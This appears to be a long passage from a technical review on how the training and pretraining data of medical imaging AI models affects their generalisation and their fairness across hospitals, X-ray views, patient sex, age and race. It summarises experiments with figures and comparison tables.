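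Bertrand, Hashir and Cohen (2019), in *Do Lateral Views Help Automated Chest X-ray Predictions?*, avoided this problem by using PA and lateral images of the same patients. The lateral view gave a higher AUC for 8 of 56 labels and the same AUC for 21, so the PA view was apparently better for the other 27. Using both views together did not automatically improve the results. A dataset with two views per patient is more diverse than one with PA images alone, but a model may need a different design to benefit from the added view.

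A more direct test of generalisation would train a model on PA images and test it on AP images. There is good reason to expect errors, as *PadChest* (2019) warns that a model may mistake the AP projection's magnification of the heart for disease. A model trained on both views can use the projection as a shortcut. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) analysed a model's errors on a dataset in which over a third of the images were AP. The AP images tended to be harder for the model when the patient was healthy and easier when the patient had the disease. This pattern varied between diseases, so it probably wasn't a general effect of image quality.

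Developers can also reject views that a model wasn't trained on. The disease classifier in *A clinical validation of VinDr-CXR* (2021) was trained only on PA images, so its developers added a second model to filter out all other images. This filter had an F1 score of 0.98 on 4,192 validation images. It uses the pixels rather than the DICOM headers, which are often wrong. The filter restricts the classifier to the kind of image it was trained on, but it excludes patients too ill to stand for a PA image, who may most need a quick reading.

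In MRI, part of the effect of plane comes from resolution. Software can reslice a 3D scan in any direction if its voxels are small cubes, but a scan with 5 mm slices is sharp in only one plane. None of the MRI experiments above trained on one plane and tested on another.

### Adding another hospital

Compton and colleagues found that adding a second hospital's data to the training set reduced worst-group accuracy in 43% of 108 comparisons, which covered nine labels and every ordered pair of four chest radiograph datasets. Worst-group accuracy was the lowest accuracy among four groups, the diseased and the healthy patients at each hospital. All the tests included patients from the added hospital, which favoured adding its data.

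A second hospital helps partly because it supplies more images. When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of images constant, accuracy in the worst group fell in 51% of settings. They attribute the losses to the hospital shortcut. In 37 of the 47 settings that got worse, accuracy rose for patients whom the shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others, as expected. The shortcut is also easy to learn. Given only the central 8 × 8 pixels of a radiograph, a network could identify which of the four datasets it came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

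One remedy is to discard images until the disease is equally common at both hospitals. This improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 settings, but it beat training on one hospital in only 33 of those. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 settings where the second hospital had helped, probably because it discarded data.

These results are consistent with pooling improving models on average. Compton and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zech and others in which training on data from two hospitals improved overall accuracy and AUC. Accuracy in the worst group also depends on the cut-off for calling a scan diseased. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 16%, so these models were missing most cases in some group anyway. A hospital would choose a different cut-off before using such a model, which might remove some of the losses.

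Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied which hospitals' data to add to a training set. Their models predicted deaths in intensive care from patient records, so the results are not direct evidence about scans. For one hospital, training on its own data gave an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. A mixture of data from all the hospitals gave 0.842, the same as the hospital's own data alone.

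Shen and colleagues tested whether differences between the 12 hospitals correlated with how well a model transferred, which bears on the claim that readers can derive generalisation from reported parameters. Differences in patients' age, sex and race, and in death rates, had no significant correlation with transfer, although the result for race was borderline (p = 0.05). A measure based on the full records, obtained by training a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart, was a better but still weak guide. Its correlation with the change in performance was −0.30, which explains about 9% of the variation. Scan parameters might do better for images, but they had none to test.

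The choice of hospitals can also affect subgroups differently from the average. At the same hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals lowered accuracy in the worst-performing demographic subgroup from 75% to 50%, although the AUC rose. Shen and colleagues suspect that small numbers explain the fall.

Newer work on images is more favourable to pooling. When Zan Grande and colleagues trained on equal shares of the two BraTS datasets, the FLAIR model scored 0.750. That is a few points below the models trained and tested on a single dataset, but far above the 0.582 of the model trained on the 2020 dataset and tested on the 2024 one without adaptation. Finetuning on 10–20% of the new dataset also recovered most of the loss. *SpurBreast* (2025) describes a breast MRI dataset deliberately built with links to patient characteristics and imaging equipment, so that researchers can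 study a known shortcut instead of inferring one from a pattern of errors.

### Synthetic contrast as a substitute

If models fail because their training data contains too few kinds of contrast, developers may be able to generate images with other contrasts instead of collecting more scans. *A Learning Strategy for Contrast-agnostic MRI Segmentation* (2020) introduced a method called SynthSeg, and Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021) later presented it in *SynthSeg* for brain scans of any contrast and resolution. The method needs only label maps, which are 3D outlines of the structures in a brain. For each training image, a program distorts the shapes slightly, gives every structure a random brightness, and adds blur, noise and uneven shading. The network then has to find the same structures whether fluid is black, white or grey.

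Many of these images are deliberately made to look unlike anything a scanner could produce. *Deep infant brain segmentation from multi-contrast MRI* (2025) explains that training on an exaggerated range of images should make a model less dependent on any particular type. In the 2020 experiments, SynthSeg worked on four MRI contrasts. Within a single contrast, it generalised to other datasets better than a network trained on real images of that contrast.

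Valabregue, Khemir and colleagues (2026), in *SIAM*, took this further with label maps from six people, each of which took weeks to make by hand. They generated 3,000 synthetic images from these maps, varying the thickness of the brain's cortex as well as the contrast. They tested the model on 301 people in eight datasets, which included T1, T2 and CT scans and patients from newborns upwards. It matched or beat existing methods on brain structures. A table of the real scans used to train this network would have a zero in every row, so it would be a badly misleading guide to how well the network generalises.

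The abdomen is a harder test. Krishnaswamy, Ciausu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking of Deep Learning Methods for Generic MRI Multi-Organ Abdominal Segmentation*, compared a SynthSeg-style model, ABDSynth, with three models trained on real scans. One test dataset, CHAOS, has three sequences from each of 20 healthy people. The table gives the average Dice for the liver, spleen and two kidneys:

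| Model | Training data | T1 in-phase | T1 out-of-phase | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRSegmentator | 2,649 real MRI and CT scans, several T1 and T2 types | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| TotalSegmentator MRI | 1,088 real MRI and CT scans, various sequences | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ABDSynth | Synthetic images from 128 CT label maps | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| MRISegmentator-Abdomen | 780 real MRI scans, T1 only | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

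On the T1 scans, ABDSynth, which was trained on varied synthetic images, did better than the model trained on a narrow set of real scans but worse than both models trained on varied real scans. It also failed to produce any outline for several patients. Its network is less than half the size of the others, so the training data may not explain the whole difference.

The model in the last row trained only on T1 scans, but oddly it did worst on T1 scans and had excellent scores on T2 scans. Krishnaswamy and colleagues attribute its poor results to unfamiliar sequences, which doesn't fit this pattern, and mention image resolution as another possible cause. Whatever the reason, "T1-weighted" is evidently too broad a label to show which scans a model can handle.

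Synthetic images add much less when a developer already has suitable real ones. For heart segmentation in *LISynSeg* (2026), training on synthetic images alone gave an MRI Dice 5.9 points lower than training on real images. Using both raised Dice by 0.2 points on MRI and lowered it by 0.1 on CT. In *Synthetic-to-Real Transfer in Cerebral Microbleed Generation and Segmentation* (2026), adding synthetic brain scans to 78 real ones raised the share of tiny bleeds detected from 85.4% to 87.7%, but also raised false alarms from 1.1 to 1.8 per scan. Studies also disagree on how to combine the two. *Segmenting infant brains across magnetic fields* (2025) recommends pretraining on synthetic images and then finetuning on real ones, because mixing them generally makes results worse.

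Synthetic contrast can replace much of the variety in collected MRI sequences when the task is to outline normal anatomy. A kidney has the same shape on every sequence, so the model can safely learn to ignore its brightness. But diagnosis often depends on brightness, and a model trained to ignore contrast would miss the changes between contrast phases that identify a typical liver cancer. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) warns that models may handle rare lesions poorly if the synthetic images cover only healthy anatomy and common diseases. *Pathological MRI Segmentation by Synthetic Pathological Data Generation in Fetuses and Neonates* (2025) reports better segmentation after changing healthy label maps to imitate conditions such as enlarged ventricles, but this method requires developers to know which conditions to imitate.

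Even if the method succeeded completely, developers would still need to report their training data, but the sequence counts would matter less and the source of the label maps would matter more. Valabregue and colleagues point out that FreeSurfer, a common program for labelling brain scans, includes part of a neighbouring structure when it outlines the putamen, a region deep in the brain. Models trained on its label maps learn the same mistake, however many contrasts the training data includes. A developer should therefore report how many people the label maps came from, their ages and diseases, and who or what drew the outlines.

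Checking the model also still requires collecting real scans and recording their sequences. *GOUHFI* (2025), a SynthSeg-style tool for MRI scanners with very strong magnetic fields, was trained on synthetic images, but the paper describes real images of different contrasts as crucial for validation.

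## Training experiments that vary patient sex, age and race

Researchers can vary the patients in a training set just as they vary the scans. Most keep the total number of images constant, so each added image of a woman replaces one of a man. If the total grows, a better score may only be due to the extra images.

### Sex

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment that most later work repeats or disputes. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, they trained a network to detect 14 diseases in chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) dataset. Images of women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training data. Each split had 48,568 images, and the male and female sets had the same number of cases of each disease. The team repeated the experiment on 20 random splits and measured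 AUC separately for men and women.

Training on one sex consistently lowered AUC for the other. At a ratio of 25:75, the average AUC for the sex in the minority was significantly lower than at 50:50. But models trained on an even split did about as well on each sex as models trained on that sex alone, with no significant difference. Halving the number of images of women therefore lowered AUC for women only slightly, apparently because the model learned enough from the images of men to compensate. The pattern also appeared in CheXpert and with two other network designs. The 20 splits all draw on the same images, though, so the significance tests probably overstate the certainty.

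One patient in the NIH dataset has 184 images, so a few people can greatly influence the results. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with one image per patient and training sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% women. The proportion of women strongly affected AUC for some diseases, but it didn't explain most of the gaps between men and women. On NIH images, the model was better at detecting a collapsed lung in men at every ratio, even when it had trained only on women, while on CheXpert images it was better in women.

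To check whether breast tissue caused the gap, Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, but the gap remained. They also tested each dataset's collapsed-lung model on the other dataset and found a large gap only on NIH test images, whichever dataset the model had trained on. At least for collapsed lung, something about the NIH test images affects the gap more than the mix of patients in the training data does.

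They suspect wrong labels. AUC rose considerably, especially on NIH, when they chose an image showing disease for each patient who had one, instead of choosing at random. They think this is because labelling software often reads "no change from previous" in a report as "no finding", so many sick patients have images labelled healthy. However, this selection also removes correctly labelled healthy images of people who were ill at another time, and those images may be harder to classify.

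*Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) tested seven sex ratios in sets of skin lesion images. Each set had 4,412 images for training and validation, and half of the images for each sex were malignant. The standard network did better on men when men made up 75% or more of the set, about equally well on both sexes when men made up 5% to 50%, and slightly better on women when it trained only on women. Preventing a gap therefore took about 220 images of men but more than about 1,100 images of women. The comparison rests on five runs per ratio, without significance tests.

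Dataset size may also matter. Raumanns and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier test by Sies and others of a commercial skin cancer network that was trained on over 150,000 images. The training data contained more men than women, but the network showed no significant sex gap on a balanced test set.

The paper on *A4-MR* (2026), a pretrained model for brain MRI, gives a clearer comparison of size and mix. The researchers trained a small classifier on the model's output to detect Alzheimer's disease, using women only, men only or everyone. Its AUC was:

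| Training patients | Tested on women | Tested on men |
|---|---|---|
| Women only | 0.828 | 0.853 |
| Men only | 0.848 | 0.859 |
| Everyone | 0.870 | 0.892 |

The differences between the first two rows are not significant. Training on all patients improved results for both sexes, which the researchers attribute to the larger number of patients. They varied only the small classifier's training data, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the pretraining data lacked one sex. Scanner make had a much larger effect in another dataset in the same paper, where a classifier trained only on GE scans lost 10 to 18 AUC points on Siemens scans.

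Balanced data don't guarantee equal results. In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection*, Klingenberg and colleagues found better results for women even though they had balanced their training data by sex, as Raumanns and colleagues note. With A4-MR, scores were slightly but not significantly higher for men.

### Age

Raumanns and colleagues also varied age, with equal numbers of men and women and of malignant and benign lesions. The number of images differed between the three mixes:

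| Mix | Training images | Aged 50 or under | Aged 81 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 4,740 | 35% (about 1,660) | 5% (about 240) |
| Balanced | 4,120 | 20% (about 820) | 20% (about 820) |
| Older | 2,348 | 5% (about 120) | 35% (about 820) |

AUC was highest for the youngest patients and lowest for the oldest, whatever age mix the model trained on. AUC for the youngest group fell only slightly even when the training set had about 120 images of them, so a shortage of images can't be the main reason for the age gap. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that wrinkles and changes in pigment make lesions harder to recognise on older skin.

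The age mix of the training data still had some effect. Performance on patients aged 71 to 80 was better with the balanced mix than with the younger one. The older mix is harder to judge because its training set was about half the size of the others. It had no more images of patients over 80 than the balanced set, and fewer of younger patients.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the best results for patients aged 40 to 64 in three chest radiograph datasets, and links the poorer results in younger and older patients to their smaller share of the data. The researchers didn't change the mix of ages, so this is only a correlation. Older patients' radiographs might also be harder to read, as the skin images seem to be.

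Alloula and colleagues finetuned models on 11 mixes of two patient groups, from 0% to 100% of one group, with the total amount of data held constant. Their theory links the effect of the mix to how differently the pretrained model represents the two groups. On MIMIC-CXR, a model for detecting fluid around the lungs was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its finetuning data included any. However, the starting model had already trained on a random sample of the same dataset, which would have included patients of all ages. The result therefore applies to finetuning and doesn't suggest that older patients can be left out of training altogether.

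Performance on other groups depended much more on the mix of finetuning data. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the finetuning data contained none from that source. Alloula and colleagues tested whether groups benefit more from added data when they were rare in pretraining, when the starting model did badly on them, or when disease was unusually common or rare among them. None of these three common explanations consistently predicted which groups benefited. For example, patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the pretraining data, but adding more of them in finetuning didn't help.

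None of these experiments added children's scans to a training set of adults. The youngest group in the skin lesion study runs from birth to age 50, so the model could perform poorly on children even though the group's AUC is high.

### Race

Few public datasets record race, so fewer experiments vary it. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues pretrained 22 image networks on MIMIC-CXR. Some used all 180,300 training radiographs and others used a balanced set with 5,576 from each of five racial categories, including "other". For each of 13 findings, the researchers then trained a simple classifier on each network's output.

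The false positive rate is the share of images without a finding that the model wrongly flags. Within a hospital, the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates differed by a median of 8.9 percentage points after pretraining on all the images and 9.6 after pretraining on the balanced set. The median difference was 9.3 points for a network with random weights instead of pretrained ones.

Balancing the pretraining data evidently didn't narrow this gap. The balanced set was only 15% as large as the full one, which could have hidden a benefit from balancing, but the result for the random network suggests that pretraining had little effect on the gap. The experiment didn't test the effect of the racial mix in the last stage of training, where the classifiers always used images from all the datasets, without balancing by race.

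### Rebalancing and new hospitals

Weng and colleagues cite earlier work on chest radiographs in which simply balancing the groups was among the most effective ways to reduce gaps between them. Raumanns and colleagues compared their standard network with two more elaborate methods. One trained the network to predict the patient's sex or age as well as the diagnosis, and the other penalised it for retaining information about sex or age. Both helped in some of the sets with a female majority, but neither removed the men's advantage where men were the majority.

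They also tested all their models, without further training, on 1,179 smartphone photographs from Brazil and on 1,011 images from another collection taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. AUC fell on both sets. The sex ratio in training also made less difference than on the original test images, so there was a smaller gap for balancing to remove. On the smartphone photographs, the models still performed best on patients aged 50 or under.

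In a 2024 study, Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and others adjusted radiology, dermatology and eye-imaging models to perform fairly on their original data. Lotfinia and colleagues report that these models were not consistently fair on new datasets. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Zhang advises hospitals to train models on their own data when they have enough. A balanced training set is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model on patient subgroups at the hospital that will use it.

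### Recognising race from an image

Models can identify a patient's race from a radiograph, which radiologists generally can't do. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. On datasets not used for training, AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for chest radiographs and 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT. For mammograms it was 0.81.

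Patient characteristics did not fully explain how well the models predicted race from images. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, the recorded diagnoses at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build 0.65, while the images gave more than 0.95. Removing bone density information from the images made little difference. Models given one ninth of the image usually did almost as well as those given the whole, so the signal isn't confined to one part of the body.

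Gichoya and colleagues noted that all patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert had their scans in the same locations and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". William Lotter examined this assumption in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024). According to a summary in Sutariya and Petersen's *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), he found that technical parameters such as the view contribute heavily to a model's ability to recognise race. Lotter also set a separate decision threshold for each view, which reduced a racial difference in underdiagnosis, the error of calling a sick patient healthy. A developer can make that change without retraining the model or knowing any patient's race.

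Yayan warns in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026) that a view reflects the patient's condition as well as the technique. A view could therefore carry information about race. If one racial group tends to arrive sicker, or goes to a different ward, it will have a different mix of views.

A model that can recognise race doesn't necessarily use it for diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose disease on frontal images from MIMIC-CXR, and then trained a race classifier on its output. The classifier's AUC was 0.64, far below what Gichoya and colleagues got by training whole networks to predict race. A diagnostic model apparently retains only part of the racial information in an image.

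They also tried to remove some of that information by cropping each image to a box around the lungs, or by blacking out everything outside the lungs. On CheXpert, which they had kept out of training, the results were:

| Image preparation | AUC for race | AUC for diagnosis | Average racial gap in diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
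| Blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Blacking out removed the most racial information, but it made diagnosis worse and didn't narrow the gap. Cropping narrowed the gap slightly on CheXpert, but on MIMIC-CXR the gap rose from 0.033 to 0.035. The MIMIC-CXR test set had only about 35 cases per disease in each racial group, so such a small change is weak evidence that cropping had any effect there.

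### Cross-tabulating race and acquisition

Lotter's result means that separate totals for race and view are not enough. Suppose a model wrongly flags 30% of healthy AP images and 10% of healthy PA images, whatever the patient's race. If 60% of one group's healthy images are AP and 40% of another's are, the groups' false positive rates are 22% and 18%. The model would appear to treat the groups differently, although its false positive rate for each view is the same in both. A curator can show the difference in views with a table of race by view, split by diagnosis.

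Tables of patient sex, age and race should also list the hospital. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined test patients from their datasets, 40 of 117 models had a significant racial gap in AUC, but none did within MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert alone. All the Hispanic patients came from MIMIC-CXR and most of the Asian patients from CheXpert, so the combined comparison of races was partly a comparison of two hospitals.

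View and hospital don't fully explain the racial difference in false positive rate. The difference was significant in 114 of the 117 models when the researchers compared patients within each hospital, and in 102 when they compared only images with the same view. When they also held age constant, it was significant in 88. Some of the decline may come from the smaller groups, which make real differences harder to detect. The researchers did not hold the scanner or its settings constant, which Lotter's work suggests could matter.

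### Competing explanations

Larrazabal and colleagues have the strongest evidence that under-representation causes performance gaps, because when they changed the mix of men and women in the training data, the AUC changed with it. Raumanns and colleagues found the same in skin images. Both teams made disease equally common in their images of men and women, so differences in prevalence can't explain either result. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) describes a heart MRI segmentation model that was trained mostly on White patients and was most accurate for them.

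Weng and colleagues accept that the mix of patients matters, but dispute that it explains most of the performance gaps. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives other possible explanations, including label errors and tasks that are harder in one group. For example, the shadow of the breast can hide disease from both radiologists and models. Weng and colleagues' cropping experiment is evidence against the breast-shadow explanation, though cropping also removed part of the lungs.

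Some gaps also depend on the measure. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports AUPRC gaps on CheXpert of 1.6 points between the sexes and 8.7 between racial groups. AUPRC combines a model's sensitivity with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Under-representation may contribute to the racial gap, since Black patients were only 7.1% of the data, but AUPRC also tends to be lower where a disease is rarer, even if the model ranks patients equally well.

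More than one explanation may be right, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|
| Under-representation | The gap narrows as the group's share of the training data grows, and may reverse when it is the majority |
| Label quality | The gap narrows when radiologists relabel the test images |
| Prevalence | Error rates differ but AUC doesn't, and the difference narrows if disease is equally common in each group's training data |
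| Anatomy | The gap remains after training on that group alone, and appears at every hospital |
| Acquisition | The gap narrows among patients with the same view, scanner and settings |

Researchers could separate the effect of the patient mix from the effect of extra data with two series of experiments. In the first, they would train models on datasets of the same size but with different mixes. In the second, they would keep the number of patients from one group constant and add more patients from other groups. They would then test every model at two or more hospitals, on one image per patient, with labels from radiologists who had looked at the images, and compare groups within the same view, scanner and age band.

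Weng and colleagues ran parts of this test for sex, but without new labels from radiologists or matched scanners. For race, even two of the largest public datasets are too small for it. When Lotfinia and colleagues held hospital, view and age constant, a typical racial difference in AUC had to exceed about 0.14 to be distinguishable from chance. A smaller difference could still matter to patients, so the test would need data from more hospitals that record race, view and scanner for every image.

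## Experiments with pretraining data and downstream tasks

Finetuning changes a pretrained model's weights, so it could erase most of the influence of the pretraining data. To test this, researchers need to pretrain the same network on two collections of equal size, finetune both versions on the same task and compare them. Few have done so, because pretraining is expensive and most teams lack access to two suitable collections.

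### Same network, different source

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, ran this experiment with photographs of the retina. They pretrained one model on 904,170 images from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and another on 904,170 images from a community diabetes programme in Shanghai. The two collections differ in almost every way:

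| | Moorfields | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 68.9 | 47.3 |
| Under 40 | 1.5% | 27.9% |
| Over 70 | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Women | 52.8% | 36.8% |
| Ethnicity | 45.9% White, 18.7% Asian, 9.2% Black, the rest mixed, other or unreported | All Chinese |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 8.7% | 1.4% |

The cameras also differed. Zhou and colleagues pretrained models with two methods that don't need labels. A masked autoencoder is trained to reconstruct hidden parts of an image, and DINOv2 is trained to represent different versions of the same image in the same way. The team then adapted each model either by full finetuning or with a linear probe, which leaves the pretrained network unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its output.

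Neither model was consistently better on patients from its own site, which suggests that the source did not matter a lot. On Shanghai patients, the models did not differ significantly in any of 12 comparisons, which covered two eye diseases and the prediction of stroke. On Moorfields patients, the Moorfields model was significantly better in three of 12, all for stroke. On six public datasets, the models did not differ significantly in 18 of 24 comparisons, and each was significantly better in three of the other six. Zhou and colleagues think stroke is the exception because it shows only in subtle features of the blood vessels, whereas the eye diseases cause visible lesions.

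Results by age did depend on the source of the pretraining data. Among Moorfields patients, the Shanghai model was consistently better for those under 40 and the Moorfields model for those over 70. For diabetic retinopathy with a linear probe, the gaps in AUC were 0.073 and 0.047, respectively. Results by sex and ethnicity showed no such pattern. In one comparison, the Shanghai model's AUC for swelling of the retina in White patients was 0.111 higher than the Moorfields model's, although its pretraining data included only Chinese patients. Similarly, Lotfinia and colleagues found that balancing chest radiograph pretraining data by race did not narrow the racial gaps.

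The age gaps might have come from another difference between a hospital and a screening programme. To check, Zhou and colleagues swapped about 300,000 of the Moorfields images for synthetic ones with the age profile of Shanghai's under-40s. The new model did about as well overall and was significantly better at detecting diabetic retinopathy in young patients. This is fairly direct evidence that the age mix of a pretraining collection can still matter after finetuning.

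The significance tests are weaker than they look because they compare five finetuning runs on the same test patients, so they don't account for chance variation in the choice of patients or in pretraining. A gap of 0.111 with no obvious cause suggests some of the smaller gaps could also be due to chance. The age result is more convincing because it recurred across tasks and methods.

Changing the kind of image has a larger effect than changing the patients. Krones (2026), in *From pre-training to downstream performance*, pretrained a small network on 100,000 images from one source at a time, and then finetuned every version on the NIH chest radiographs. The table gives the average AUC for common chest findings on NIH images and on three datasets that he kept out of training:

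| Pretraining source | NIH | VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | PadChest (Spain) | CheXpert (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.677 | 0.591 | 0.747 | 0.625 |
| Retinal scans | 0.803 | 0.781 | 0.884 | 0.721 |
| Chest CT slices | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.868 | 0.718 |
| Chest radiographs (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.818 | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.741 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.873 | 0.725 |

Pretraining on retinal scans was far better than no pretraining. Pretraining on chest CT was no better than pretraining on retinal scans, even though chest CT shows the right organ. Slices from one CT scan resemble each other, so 100,000 of them probably contain less variety than 100,000 radiographs. The photographs come from ImageNet, a much larger collection, so that row isn't matched for size. The benefit of pretraining on radiographs instead of retinal scans varied by hospital, from 12 AUC points in Vietnam to two at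 Stanford.

*Triad* (2025) reports that, on brain and body MRI, a model pretrained on MRI beat one pretrained on CT. That fits Krones's result, but the two models differed in more than their pretraining data.

### Size against variety

A random tenth of a collection has roughly the same mix of scans as the whole, so comparing models pretrained on each comes close to testing the effect of size alone. *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography* (2025) reports that models pretrained on larger shares of one collection of head CT scans (10%, 30% and 100%) gave better results. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same with brain MRI in *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*. This comparison doesn't isolate size completely, because a tenth of the collection also has only a tenth as many scans of each rare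 disease.

In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining two existing chest radiograph models on 30,000 to 3.5 million images from the Mayo Clinic. One, MedImageInsight, learns from images with their reports, and the other, RAD-DINO, learns from images alone. On new Mayo patients, the full set raised MedImageInsight's average AUPRC for 20 labels from 50.3 to 52.8 and RAD-DINO's from 49.6 to 50.4. Some of the gain may be due to longer training, since training took about 41 hours on the largest set and 20 minutes on the smallest.

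The results were less consistent outside the Mayo Clinic. On VinDr-CXR, MedImageInsight improved from 52.0 to 58.9, but RAD-DINO fell from 60.2 to 57.7. Ilse and colleagues suspect that RAD-DINO's original pretraining data happened to suit the Vietnamese images better, and that the model lost some of what it had learned. A hospital that continues pretraining on its own scans may therefore get a model that works better locally but worse elsewhere.

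*Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of less varied pretraining data by comparing three versions of one network, all pretrained by the same method. One version used all of OpenMind, a collection of about 114,000 head and neck scans, one used only its T1-weighted scans, and one used only its higher-quality scans. Both smaller sets gave better results than the full set on five of 14 tasks, including predicting survival and outlining strokes, and worse results on four, including outlining multiple sclerosis lesions. Even for estimating age from T1-weighted scans, the T1-only version ranked below the full one. The smaller sets were also less varied, so the experiment can't separate the effects of size and variety, but it shows that reducing both can help with some tasks.

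An open challenge in 2025, FOMO25, came closer to a fair contest between collections. Teams in one track had to pretrain on FOMO60K, a shared set of 60,529 brain MRI scans from 16 public sources, while teams in the other could use any data. The finetuning sets were tiny, with 21 cases for detecting strokes, 23 for outlining meningiomas (a type of brain tumour) and 200 for estimating age. They came from India and Boston, and the test patients were Danish. Three teams entered both tracks, and Munk, Cerri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic*, give their scores:

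| Team | Data | Stroke AUC | Meningioma Dice | Average age error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOMO2JOMO | Shared | 0.782 | 0.095 | 10.96 |
| | Any | 0.625 | 0.039 | 6.80 |
| DKFZ_MIC | Shared | 0.569 | 0.171 | 13.31 |
| | Any | 0.569 | 0.252 | 13.67 |
| MIPLAB | Shared | 0.473 | 0.065 | 11.48 |
| | Any | 0.639 | 0.048 | 14.21 |

When teams could choose their own data, scores were better in three of the nine comparisons, worse in five and the same in one. The clearest gain was FOMO2JOMO's on age, which Munk and colleagues cite as an example of what supervised training on a large labelled dataset can do. Another team, Curia, pretrained on an estimated million or more CT and MRI scans and came sixth of nine in the open track. Teams also changed their networks and methods between tracks, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the data. But if larger collections reliably improved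 scores, the benefit should have been easier to see.

Pretraining helped. Of the 19 models, 16 ranked above an ordinary network trained only on the small finetuning sets. The models were still far from ready for clinical use, since the best Dice score for meningiomas in either track was 0.275.

Many published comparisons don't separate the effects of dataset size and variety. *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) describes pretraining sets that grow from about 207,000 images, all from MIMIC-CXR, to a million from 13 datasets, so any improvement could come from the extra images or the extra hospitals. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained the largest model on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans from 125 sources, and it beat earlier models on most kinds of task. They write that they can't tell whether the gains came from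 scale, diversity, the combination of scan types or the selection of data, because testing each explanation would require pretraining again.

They also tested finetuned models on datasets from other sites. Their convolutional network had a Dice score of 74.9 out of 100 on these datasets with pretraining and 70.4 without it. With pretraining, it kept 88.8% of its score from the original sites, compared with 87.4% without. Pretraining raised accuracy at both old and new sites but only slightly reduced the loss from moving between them.

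Models pretrained on smaller datasets sometimes match or beat those pretrained on larger ones, though usually with a different method. Huang and colleagues' model, pretrained on 1.55 million scans, beat NeuroVFM, which was pretrained on about five million, but they fully finetuned their own model and not NeuroVFM. In *GreenRFM*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) matched a much larger CT model with 1% of its data by using a language model to turn radiology reports into diagnostic labels for training. These results are good evidence that the number of scans is a poor guide to quality, but they don't show that variety is a better one.

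### Classification, segmentation and report writing

A model that does well at diagnosis can be nearly useless for segmentation. In FOMO25, the team with the highest stroke AUC in either track (0.789) had a Dice score of 0.003 for meningioma segmentation. The team that ranked first for meningiomas in the shared-data track ranked sixth for strokes.

Classification tasks such as diagnosis assign one label to the whole scan, while segmentation labels every voxel, the 3D equivalent of a pixel. A network that learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image must encode where things are. One that learns to match whole images to each other, or to their reports, can do well without encoding the exact position of an edge. Munk and colleagues found that reconstruction tended to suit segmentation, whereas a mixture of the two approaches tended to suit classification.

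Report writing needs both kinds of information, but a model that learns from reports can only learn what radiologists write down, and they often leave out the exact position of tubes and catheters. When both were trained on the same 3.5 million Mayo images, MedImageInsight was better than RAD-DINO at classifying findings and at including them in written reports. RAD-DINO was better at reporting misplaced tubes, and much better at outlining them. For feeding tubes, its average worst-point error was 24.8, against 58.9 for MedImageInsight.

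The amount of data needed also depended on the task. Thirty thousand Mayo images were enough for MedImageInsight to beat its original version at detecting rib fractures, but both models needed a million for naming findings in written reports. A developer who tested only rib fractures would have badly underestimated how much data report writing takes.

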